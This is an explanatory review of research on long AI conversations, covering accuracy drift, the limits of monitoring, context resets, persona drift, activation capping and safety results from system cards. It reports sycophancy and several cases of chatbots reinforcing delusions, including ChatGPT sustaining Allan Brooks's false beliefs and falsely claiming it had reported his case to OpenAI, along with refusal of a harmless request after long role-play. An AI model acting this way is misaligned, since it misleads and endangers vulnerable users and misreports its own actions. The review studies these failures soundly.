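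| Model | Main change over the session | Sessions ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Missed responses rose from 12.7% in the eighth minute to 70.2% in the ninth | 96.7% |
| PersonaPlex | Conversation quality fell from 4.90 to 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5 | not the main problem |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Conversation quality fell from 4.62 to 1.03 | about 30% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | The typical delay before a response rose from 0.39 to 1.89 seconds | 66.7% |

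In the last minute, the speech of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat hardly matched the text they were meant to say. MiniCPM-o still scored above 4 for quality when it responded, but it missed 75.8% of its chances to respond. The figures for the last minutes come only from sessions that lasted that long, so they may overstate the models' performance.

Kim and colleagues also tested recall by telling the models a fact and asking about it after up to ten minutes of silence. MiniCPM-o gave the right answer 85% to 87% of the time, whatever the delay. It also stopped responding in most long conversations, which a recall test alone would not have revealed. PersonaPlex forgot the fact within five minutes, as expected, since it keeps only about four minutes of context.

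These numbers don't apply to text chats, because a speech model has to process sound, timing and its own voice along with the words, and ten minutes is short for a text chat. But results from the four models show that a long session can fail in several ways, and that a service that monitors only one of them may miss the others.

### What a service can see without the right answers

Unlike an experimenter, a chat service usually doesn't have the right answers, so it would have to detect the fall in accuracy from some other signal. Şenol tested three possible signals. For each turn, GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies from the same context.

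- **Consistency** is the share of pairs among these replies that give the same answer.
- **Coherence** measures how rarely neighbouring steps in the reasoning contradict each other.
- **Stability** measures how similar the reasoning is across the three replies.

All the measures run from 0 to 1. With the full history, they changed as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
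| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency and coherence fell far less than accuracy, and the repeated replies became more alike. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A service that monitored these measures but not accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem.

A likely explanation is that a model can reason correctly from a wrong starting point. If it starts from 60 crates in a warehouse that holds 40, every step of its calculation can follow from the last, and three attempts can all reach the same wrong total. The study used only GPT-4o-mini to generate the repeated replies, so the results for consistency and stability may not hold for other models.

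Checks for contradictions have a similar weakness. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), four open models had to satisfy a growing set of conditions, and a program reported contradictions so that the models could fix them. The remaining errors were overwhelmingly answers that broke an earlier commitment without containing a contradiction.

The model's confidence is another possible signal of falling accuracy, but *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that persuasion by the user can weaken the link between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

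### How large a fall would show up

Even a service that could mark every answer would need enough answers to tell a real fall in accuracy from chance. Şenol derives the smallest fall that a simple monitor can detect. The monitor averages the last W answers in each of m conversations, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

Let p₀ be the accuracy before the fall and p₁ the accuracy after it. A single answer has a standard deviation of σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the fall and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it. If the answers are independent, the average of mW answers has a standard deviation of σ₀/√(mW) before and σ₁/√(mW) after.

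To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the alarm threshold has to be

p₀ − z(1−α)σ₀/√(mW),

where z(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. To detect the fall with probability β, this threshold has to lie at least z(β)σ₁/√(mW) above the new accuracy p₁. The fall δ = p₀ − p₁ therefore has to be at least

δ = (z(1−α)σ₀ + z(β)σ₁) / √(mW).

Take an accuracy of 0.8 before the fall, a window of 20 turns, a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection. Then z(1−α) is 1.645, z(β) is 0.842 and σ₀ is 0.4. For one conversation, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24, since a fall to 0.56 gives σ₁ = 0.496 and

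(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 = 0.24.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable fall, one check | Smallest detectable fall, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column is for a monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100. It has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so each check has to be stricter. If the errors cluster, the smallest detectable fall is larger still.

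In Şenol's simulations, the smallest fall in accuracy that the more complicated detectors could pick up was about 0.5 with a single conversation, 0.2 with six and 0.1 with 18. Pooling conversations helps because the random variation cancels out. But a service that pools them learns only that long conversations are going wrong in general, so the users whose chats are failing still get no warning.

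The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 went unnoticed because the service has no marked answers, and because accuracy starts to fall at the first turn, which leaves no period of stable accuracy to compare with. By the time the monitor has collected its first 20 answers, most of the fall has already happened. The formula doesn't explain why the fall was missed, since a fall of 0.5 is large enough to show up in 20 marked answers from one conversation.

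Şenol also tested whether monitors could detect planned changes in difficulty in conversations with a state summary, where accuracy was otherwise steady. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma. It also raised false alarms in six of the 12 conversations without a change for Llama and three of 12 for Gemma. Because of a design fault, the main monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, though some changes came at turn 34. After Şenol removed this limit, a monitor based on coherence still caught only five to eight of the 18 changes per model.

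### Resetting the chat when uncertainty rises

The main positive result comes from a method that looks at the model's uncertainty. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, measure how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 0.69.

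ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with that of the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the chat is reset in three steps:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one complete request.
2. It answers this request in a new context, without the earlier conversation.
3. The chat continues from the new request and answer.

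Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO with five models on five of Laban and Hayashi's sharded tasks. They set each model's threshold on about 80 separate examples from the arithmetic task and used it for all five. Compared with ordinary sharded conversations, average performance rose by 56.6%, aptitude rose by 24.7% and unreliability fell by 35.3%. The table compares the average scores of two models with those for simpler remedies:

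| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| One piece per turn | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

These gains look too large for the number of resets. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces, and a task had about six pieces, so at most 12% of its conversations could have included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would have risen by only 12 points, but it rose by 24. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 27.5 points is also too large, since resets could have affected at most 21% of its conversations.

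The most likely reason is that Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with scores for ordinary conversations taken from Laban and Hayashi's study, and did not run those conversations again. Any difference between the two studies in the questions, the simulated user or the model version would then count as an effect of ERGO.

Most or all of the reported fall in unreliability could also come from using fewer runs. Khalid and colleagues ran each task three times, while the older scores come from ten runs. On a task that a model solves half the time, the usual calculation gives an expected unreliability of about 98 with ten runs but only 60 with three.

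A comparison of different kinds of reset is more convincing, because Khalid and colleagues ran every kind themselves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions per task. On the tool-calling task, ERGO raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a reset after every five pieces and 4.5 for resets at random. It also used fewer resets than either. On the database task, ERGO raised accuracy by 40.0 points and the fixed schedule by 26.1, but ERGO used 96 resets and the schedule 44. So the timing of the resets seems to matter, though the evidence comes from one small model and few questions.

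ERGO also has practical limits. A service needs token probabilities to use it, and OpenAI supplied them for only the 20 most likely tokens. A reset also discards the model's replies, which could harm a chat where the user wants to keep working on an earlier draft. The test inputs averaged about 300 tokens, so the tests don't show whether ERGO would detect a slow decline over a hundred turns. Şenol did not record token probabilities and so could not test this.

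Other studies suggest that entropy can help detect errors, but not reliably. In *REWIND* (2026), a model answered the same maths problems several times. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher average entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that whether wrong answers have higher or lower entropy depends on the software that runs the model. In two of its setups, long wrong answers tended to have low entropy, so checking for high entropy would miss them.

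Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also look for signs of failure there. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state at the end of every user message as a long list of numbers and tracked how it moved from turn to turn. In failed conversations, the state reversed direction more often and stayed within a narrower range. When these signs appeared, their system switched on extra reasoning. This raised the success rate on τ-Bench, a test with simulated airline and shop customers, from 24.1% to 39.6% and cut token use by 11.2%.

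That is a useful gain, but the signs were often weak. For the airline customers, the difference in range between successful and failed conversations was not statistically significant. The experiments used three open models with at most 32 billion parameters. A company that rents its model from another provider usually can't see the internal states.

Şenol suggests that any service could check for a fall in accuracy by occasionally asking the model the same question again without the history, or with a separately kept record, and comparing the two answers. A difference would be a reason to look more closely, though it wouldn't show which answer was right. On the short maths problems, Şenol tried a simpler version that compared only whether the model was ready to answer with and without its earlier replies. This version predicted a loss of accuracy barely better than chance, and nobody has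 yet tested the comparison of answers in long conversations.

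## Do instructions, character and safeguards hold in long conversations?

A model can stay accurate and still stop behaving as its developer intended. Suppose a company's system prompt tells the model to tutor by asking questions and never to give solutions. If the model starts giving solutions at turn 40, they may all be correct, in which case a monitor that checks accuracy would not detect the problem.

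### Why a system prompt can lose influence

The rules in the system prompt are still in the context at turn 100, unless the service has summarised the history and dropped some of them. But the prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. In the imaginary chat with a 2,000-token system prompt, the prompt makes up 95% of the context at the first turn, 30% at the tenth and 4% at the hundredth. If the model gave every token equal attention, the prompt's share of the attention would shrink at the same rate.

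Models can do better than that because they are trained to prioritize the system prompt. In the softmax formula, the prompt's tokens would keep half of the attention at turn 100 if their relevance scores were 3.2 points higher than the other tokens'. The prompt can therefore still dominate as the history grows, but its tokens need higher relevance scores to do so.

The history also contains examples of behavior that can conflict with the instructions. If the tutor gives away one solution at turn 12, that reply stays in the context as an example of how the tutor responds. In the air traffic control experiment, such examples determined whether models with an overloaded prompt kept following their instructions.

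In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots a system prompt each, let them talk to each other, and found significant "instruction drift" within eight rounds. They attributed this partly to attention decay, in which the model attends less to the system prompt over a long exchange. The models they tested, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, are now long out of date. Having two models talk to each other also makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the models' influence on each other.

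### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues avoided this weakness by giving every model the same user messages. They tested seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the office manager Michael Scott. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same conversations without a character.

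Each conversation ran to more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, for example about its favourite book, and in others the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. This is a fair test of the effect of the history because the questions don't get harder as the conversation gets longer.

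| What the test measured | After interviews | After ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | Fell | Fell further |
| Quality on general instructions | Rose to the level without a character | Rose, then fell |
| Obeying exact rules about the answer's form | No clear trend | Fell |
| Refusing unsafe requests | Rose | Rose |
| Refusing harmless requests | Rose | No rise |

The results on exact rules are the weakest, since most of the changes were not statistically significant. The loss of character is much clearer and appeared in the characters' knowledge, style and personality. It was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. The longest conversation had 110,000 tokens and fitted easily into the model's context window, so the character description was still in the input.

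Models playing a character reverted towards their default behaviour as conversations went on. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from those of the same model without a character, and found 41% fewer of them at the end of the conversations than at the start. When asked at the start how to stage a massacre for a TV show, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, gave a lurid answer. After 102 rounds it refused, even though the request was harmless.

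Returning to its default behavior can therefore make a model safer but still ruin the product. The tutor, for example, would become an ordinary assistant that answers the pupil's question. Fictional characters are an extreme case, though, and a job role closer to the default may last longer.

As the conversations went on, the character description became a smaller part of the context, and the models' own replies added more and more examples of ordinary behaviour. The experiment can't show which cause matters most. Interviews probably keep supplying examples of the character, which may be why the character faded less in them.

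### The Assistant Axis

The default these models return to is also a character, the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

The researchers found the direction in four steps:

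1. They drew up 275 roles, including reviewer, gamer, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted out the answers that did not take on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
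4. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the average of the role vectors:

v = average for the default assistant − average for all the roles

The vector v is the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply's activations onto it gives a number, which is higher when the reply is closer to the default assistant.

One could compute such a difference for any two sets of answers, so it needs checking. In a separate analysis, the roles differed most along a similar direction in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when given the role of an economist.

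### Which conversations move a model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each. During coding and writing help, the three models stayed close to the default. They moved far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

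The researchers then tested how well the latest user message predicts the position of the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

If so, a change of subject would be enough to return a model to its normal range. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a dishonest information broker, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned it to that range. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the runs.

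But the regression is weaker evidence than it looks. It pools coding questions with emotional confessions, so part of its success may come from differences between these kinds of conversation. The latest message also depends on everything before it. A distressed user who has been told for ten turns that nobody else understands them will write a different eleventh message from one who has been given good advice.

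A model that has moved away from its default assistant character isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

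### Limiting the movement

The researchers also tried to stop the drift with a method they call activation capping. For a model's activations h at a given layer, they apply the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. Everything about the activations that doesn't lie along the axis stays the same.

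The researchers set the limit, τ, near the default assistant's typical position and applied the rule in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that use a role to draw out harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Because the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, the results may somewhat overstate how well the rule works.

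The evidence for long conversations is a few replayed examples. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new form of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality and added, "You're touching the edges of something real". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised serious distress.

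The user's messages were fixed in these replays, so the replays don't show how a person would have reacted to the more careful replies. None of the three models is a frontier model or reasoned before answering, and the long conversations mostly involved simulated users. Capping also requires access to the model's activations.

### What OpenAI says about long interactions

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests and to direct people in crisis to help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards work best in short exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones, because some of the effect of safety training may wear off as a conversation continues. ChatGPT might rightly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, but much later in the same chat give an answer that violates the safeguards.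 OpenAI gave no figures and did not say how long a conversation has to be before this happens.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". In the test conversations, users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The conversations came from real situations that OpenAI had selected because models were likely to fail in them. The announcement doesn't define reliability or give the number of turns. The same model scored 91% on a general set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, but the two sets are different, so the higher score doesn't show that long conversations are safer.

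Risks that no single message reveals are harder to handle. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training for cases where a request looks ordinary on its own but alarming given something the user said earlier. In long conversations of this kind, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI doesn't publish the rates behind these percentages, but if the share of safe responses rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before, or it would have passed 100%. At least a third of the responses in that test therefore fell short before the update, half a year after the 95% figure. Both results can be true, because a model can be good at refusing an open request for instructions and still miss a risk that emerges gradually.

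Here the model needs the earlier conversation, because a reply based only on the latest message would be more dangerous. A long history can therefore reduce harm as well as cause it.

### Simulated users in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's system cards now include tests in which a simulated user keeps talking to the model and adapts to its replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of that model, gives the percentage of the model's messages that complied with safety policy:

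| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

The self-harm score rose sharply in June and then dropped again with the new models. OpenAI says the drop for Sol is statistically significant, but that undesirable responses did not increase in its trials with real users. It planned to investigate why the two results differed.

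These percentages are per message, but a user in crisis experiences a whole conversation. If violations were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have none 71% of the time at a per-message rate of 96.7%, and only 35% of the time at 90.1%. In practice violations probably cluster, so more conversations will be without violations than these estimates imply. The tests are also deliberately difficult and leave out the product's extra safeguards, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

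In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the newer model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The August decline therefore didn't continue, but it shows that replacing a model can undo an improvement in long conversations.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, reports child-safety results for five Claude models tested without a system prompt. The models gave harmless answers to between 99.9% and 100% of harmful single requests. When a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over a conversation, they behaved appropriately throughout in 84% to 89% of conversations.

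The gap doesn't measure the effect of length, because a conversation counts as a success only if every reply is acceptable, and the simulated user has a plan. But the card also reports that the four models available in Anthropic's consumer product scored 96% to 100% on the conversations when given that product's system prompt. A good system prompt evidently kept working throughout these conversations.

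This matters because Anthropic relies on the prompt to correct weaknesses in its models. When Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt and said it would work on the model itself for later releases. Developers who use the model with a weaker prompt don't get this protection.

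Anthropic's reviewers also read transcripts of Fable 5.1 and found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive, but lists sustaining a judgement over a long conversation as something to improve. Axios reported in May 2026 that, in tests by the company Mpathic, the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation.

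### Does the model agree more as the chat goes on?

Agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, is a subtler failure than giving forbidden instructions because each reply may look merely friendly. A Stanford team studied chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. The logs covered 19 users and nearly 400,000 messages in about 5,000 conversations, according to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Maps How Chatbots Reinforce Delusions and Risky Behavior*. Futurism reported that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

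That is an overall share, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots became more agreeable over time. Messages in which the user declared romantic interest, or the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers leave open whether such messages keep people talking or people who talk for a long time bring the subject up. The study also can't show how common any of this is, because it covered only 19 users, all of whom reported harm.

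Dohnány et al., in *Nature Mental Health*, propose a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendency to agree strengthens a vulnerable user's belief, the user expresses the belief more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply moves further in the same direction. Computer simulations show that such a loop can work in principle, but they don't measure how strong it is in real chats.

### The case of Allan Brooks

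The best-documented example of such a conversation took place in May 2025. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, was discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT when he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. Fortune (2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours during a crisis of around three weeks. That works out to about 14 hours a day.

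Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, which it urged him to report to the US National Security Agency. Brooks had doubts, but in a summary of the case by psychiatrists, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty occasions on which ChatGPT reassured him that the discovery was real. Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him.

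When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied, falsely, that it had done so and that human reviewers would see the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which first told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

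A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, several times more than any of the ChatGPT context windows described earlier, so the model could only have been working from part of the conversation at any time. If the first sceptical questions had dropped out of its context, most of the remaining messages, from both the user and the model, already treated the discovery as real.

The transcripts show that a commercial chatbot could sustain a user's delusion for weeks, despite dozens of direct requests for an honest opinion, and that nothing in the product stopped it. They can't show how often this happens. They also can't show that the conversation's length caused it, since Brooks kept returning to the same subject and asking for the same reassurance. According to Fortune, Google's Gemini helped him escape the delusion. Its better answer could be due to the presumed lack of shared history or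 to its being a different model.

### Length, subject and persistence

In all these cases, the model may appear to drift because the context is long, because the subject draws it away from its default behavior, or because the user keeps trying.

A user who keeps asking can eventually get a bad reply even if the model never changes, because small risks add up over many requests. Longer conversations will therefore fail more often on a test that counts one bad reply as a failure, whether or not the risk per reply has risen.

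The effect of a conversation's subject is the best established. Lu and colleagues found different amounts of drift in conversations with the same maximum number of turns. In their role-playing study, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster during ordinary requests than during interviews, even after accounting for differences in the number of tokens. Length also played a part, since the characters faded even in the interviews.

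That study also comes closest to testing safeguards without a user who keeps pushing. Each unsafe question was the first in its conversation and followed anywhere from zero to more than a hundred rounds about things like favourite books and recipes. The models playing a character refused more often as the history grew, so a long history doesn't weaken refusals in general. But the questions were short and openly dangerous, and the study didn't test how a model responds to a user who has confided in it for three weeks.

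## What is gained and lost when the history is cut, summarised or stored elsewhere?

A chat service can send the model less than the whole conversation by leaving parts out, replacing them with shorter text, or storing them where the model can look them up. Each method can remove text that would mislead the model, but also text that later answers depend on.

In a short example conversation, a user asks for a three-course dinner menu for eight people, one of whom is allergic to nuts, and the model suggests tomato soup, mushroom risotto and pear tart. The user then says ten people are coming. The model adjusts the recipes and wrongly adds that the tart has to bake for three hours. Next, the user asks which wine goes with mushrooms. In the fourth message, the user asks for a main course they can cook the day before, and the model replaces the risotto with a vegetable lasagne. The fifth message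 is "Write the shopping list."

The model needs the number of guests, the allergy and the current menu to write a good list. The user supplied the first two, but the menu appears only in the model's replies.

### What is left for the shopping list

The simplest method is to keep only the most recent turns. If the service sends just the fourth turn and the new message, the model's input includes the lasagne but not the soup, the tart, the ten guests or the allergy, so the model might put walnuts on the list. The cut also removes the false baking time.

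A service can instead keep all the user's messages and drop the model's replies. This keeps the allergy and the change from eight guests to ten and removes the false baking time, but it also removes the menu. The model then has to invent a new one, and the list won't match the recipes the user already has.

Replacing each reply in a conversation about cooking with a one-sentence summary keeps the names of the dishes but probably loses details such as the quantities and the baking time. The model then has to estimate the quantities again. A summary can also preserve a mistake from the original reply.

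The service can also restate the user's requests in the newest message. This removes nothing by itself, so the menu and the false baking time both stay in the history. A word-for-word restatement contains both "eight" and "ten", and the model has to work out which number is current. If the service has a model rewrite the requests as one, the restatement contains only "ten", provided the rewrite is correct.

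Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with one summary and can leave the latest turns unchanged. Here the first three turns might become "dinner for ten, one nut allergy, soup, risotto and pear tart", followed by the full exchange about the lasagne. Whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. A summary that left out the allergy would still read well, so a reader who hadn't seen the conversation wouldn't notice the omission.

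A state record holds only what is currently true: ten guests, no nuts, soup, lasagne, tart. It leaves out the earlier risotto and the earlier count of eight, which could confuse the model. But it has no place for anything its designer did not foresee, such as the wine, and it doesn't help if the user wants to go back to the previous main course. A correct record worked very well in Şenol's bookkeeping conversations, where a program could update it exactly, but few ordinary chats allow that.

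Finally, the service can store the full history outside the context and let the model search it. Nothing is permanently lost, but the model has to search for the right thing. A search for "shopping list" finds nothing, because nobody has mentioned one before, and a search for "main course" may find both the risotto and the lasagne. The allergy is the most dangerous thing to miss, because when it isn't in the context, nothing in particular prompts the model to search for it.

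Some services use a narrower method for material the user didn't type. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results or old reasoning without writing a summary. If the model had looked up food prices, the service could delete the price lists and keep the reply based on them.

The methods also differ in how much they save. The table compares them using the imaginary chat from the first section, which has a 2,000-token system prompt, 100-token questions and 400-token answers. The figures are based on assumed lengths of 25 tokens for a one-sentence summary, 500 for a compacted history and 300 for a state record.

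| What the service sends at turn 100 | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Full history | 51,600 |
| Full history, with all earlier requests restated once | 61,500 |
| All the user's messages and a summary of each reply | 14,475 |
| All the user's messages, no replies | 12,000 |
| A compacted history and the last ten turns | 7,600 |
| The last exchange | 2,600 |
| A state record | 2,400 |

### Real chats with less history

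Huang and colleagues compared the full history with four reduced versions of it on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, another public collection of chat logs. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered every user message from the second turn onward, once with each of the five contexts.

GPT-5 acted as judge. It saw the whole conversation and two answers in random order, one from the full history and one from a reduced version. It then picked the better one or declared a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows for how many of the four models the reduced version was comparable to the full history:

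| Reduced version | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 | 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 | 2 |
| No history | 0 | 0 |

One-sentence summaries worked best and often beat the full history, although the reduced contexts were only about an eighth as long. Models that saw their earlier replies in full tended to rehash them. With summaries, the median answer was about 25% shorter.

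Part of the explanation is that many messages can be answered without the history. A language model classed 36.4% of user messages as largely self-contained, like the question about wine. Other messages refer to the conversation but contain enough detail to be answered without it. One user asked for a design for storage drives and then replied with a list of priorities, which a model could use without seeing the first design. But another user, who had asked for references, complained that "the second one is not working", which makes no sense without the model's reply.

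Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse because most messages depend on something earlier. A service would have to recognise which messages are self-contained before it could safely delete the history for them.

The good result for the last exchange is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues point out that 40% of messages refer back no further than the previous exchange. Taken literally, this means the other 60% refer to something older. The last exchange may still have been enough for many of these, because a model revising a program or essay often repeats the whole current version.

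### How far the comparison can be trusted

A reduced version counted as "comparable" even if it did significantly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than ten percentage points. The results therefore show that cutting the history often does little harm, but not that it does none.

The results also depend on GPT-5's judgement. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 92.5% of those on quality and 93.75% of those on staying on topic. That is reassuring, but such a small check by one person can't rule out a consistent bias. In the main test, GPT-5 also read the reasoning of the three open models, so a model could lose a comparison because its reasoning rambled, even when its answer was right.

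A limit on output may have favoured the shorter contexts. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B only 2,048. According to the judge, some answers stopped mid-sentence. If summaries made answers shorter, fewer would have hit the limit. GPT-5.2 ran with its default settings, so this problem probably didn't affect it.

The replies in the history came from the original logs, so other models had written them. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often did about as well as keeping the full history. Both versions of the experiment were limited to ten turns. Summarising each reply in one sentence may work for eight replies, but the experiment doesn't show how well a model can use two hundred such summaries.

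### Deciding message by message

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues built a filter that decides for each message whether to include them. A small classifier estimates the probability P that the judge would prefer the answer with the full history. It uses the turn number, the length of the context, the subject, and a numerical representation of the message and the history. The filter then subtracts a penalty for length:

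score = P − λ · (l / l̄),

where l is the number of tokens in the earlier replies, l̄ is the average of that number over all messages, and λ sets how much the service cares about cost. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the model gets the replies. If it doesn't, the model gets only the user's messages.

Suppose that λ is 0.1, τ is 0.25 and P is 0.4. Replies half as long as average score 0.35 and stay in the history, while replies twice as long as average score 0.2, which is below τ, and are removed.

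With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of always sending the full history while using 87% of the tokens. GPT-5 supplied both the training examples and the final verdicts, so the filter learned GPT-5's preferences, which may differ from users' preferences. The filter also worked on the other three models without retraining, which suggests that the need for old replies depends more on the conversation than on the model.

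A saving of 13% is small, and the loss of prompt caching could cancel it. At the OpenAI prices in the first section, uncached input costs 20 times as much as cached input. A filter that includes replies for one message and removes them for the next keeps changing the text near the start of the request, which interferes with caching. The summaries interfere less because the service writes each one once and never changes it.

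Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping a short summary of each turn and loading the full text only when a message requires it. In the dinner example, the model could use a summary that mentions lasagne to find the recipe.

### Repeating what the user wants

Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of restating requests on four of their sharded tasks. In the "snowball" version, every new message repeats all the pieces the user has revealed so far. In the "recap" version, the conversation runs as usual, then a final extra message repeats all the pieces and the model gets another try.

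| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
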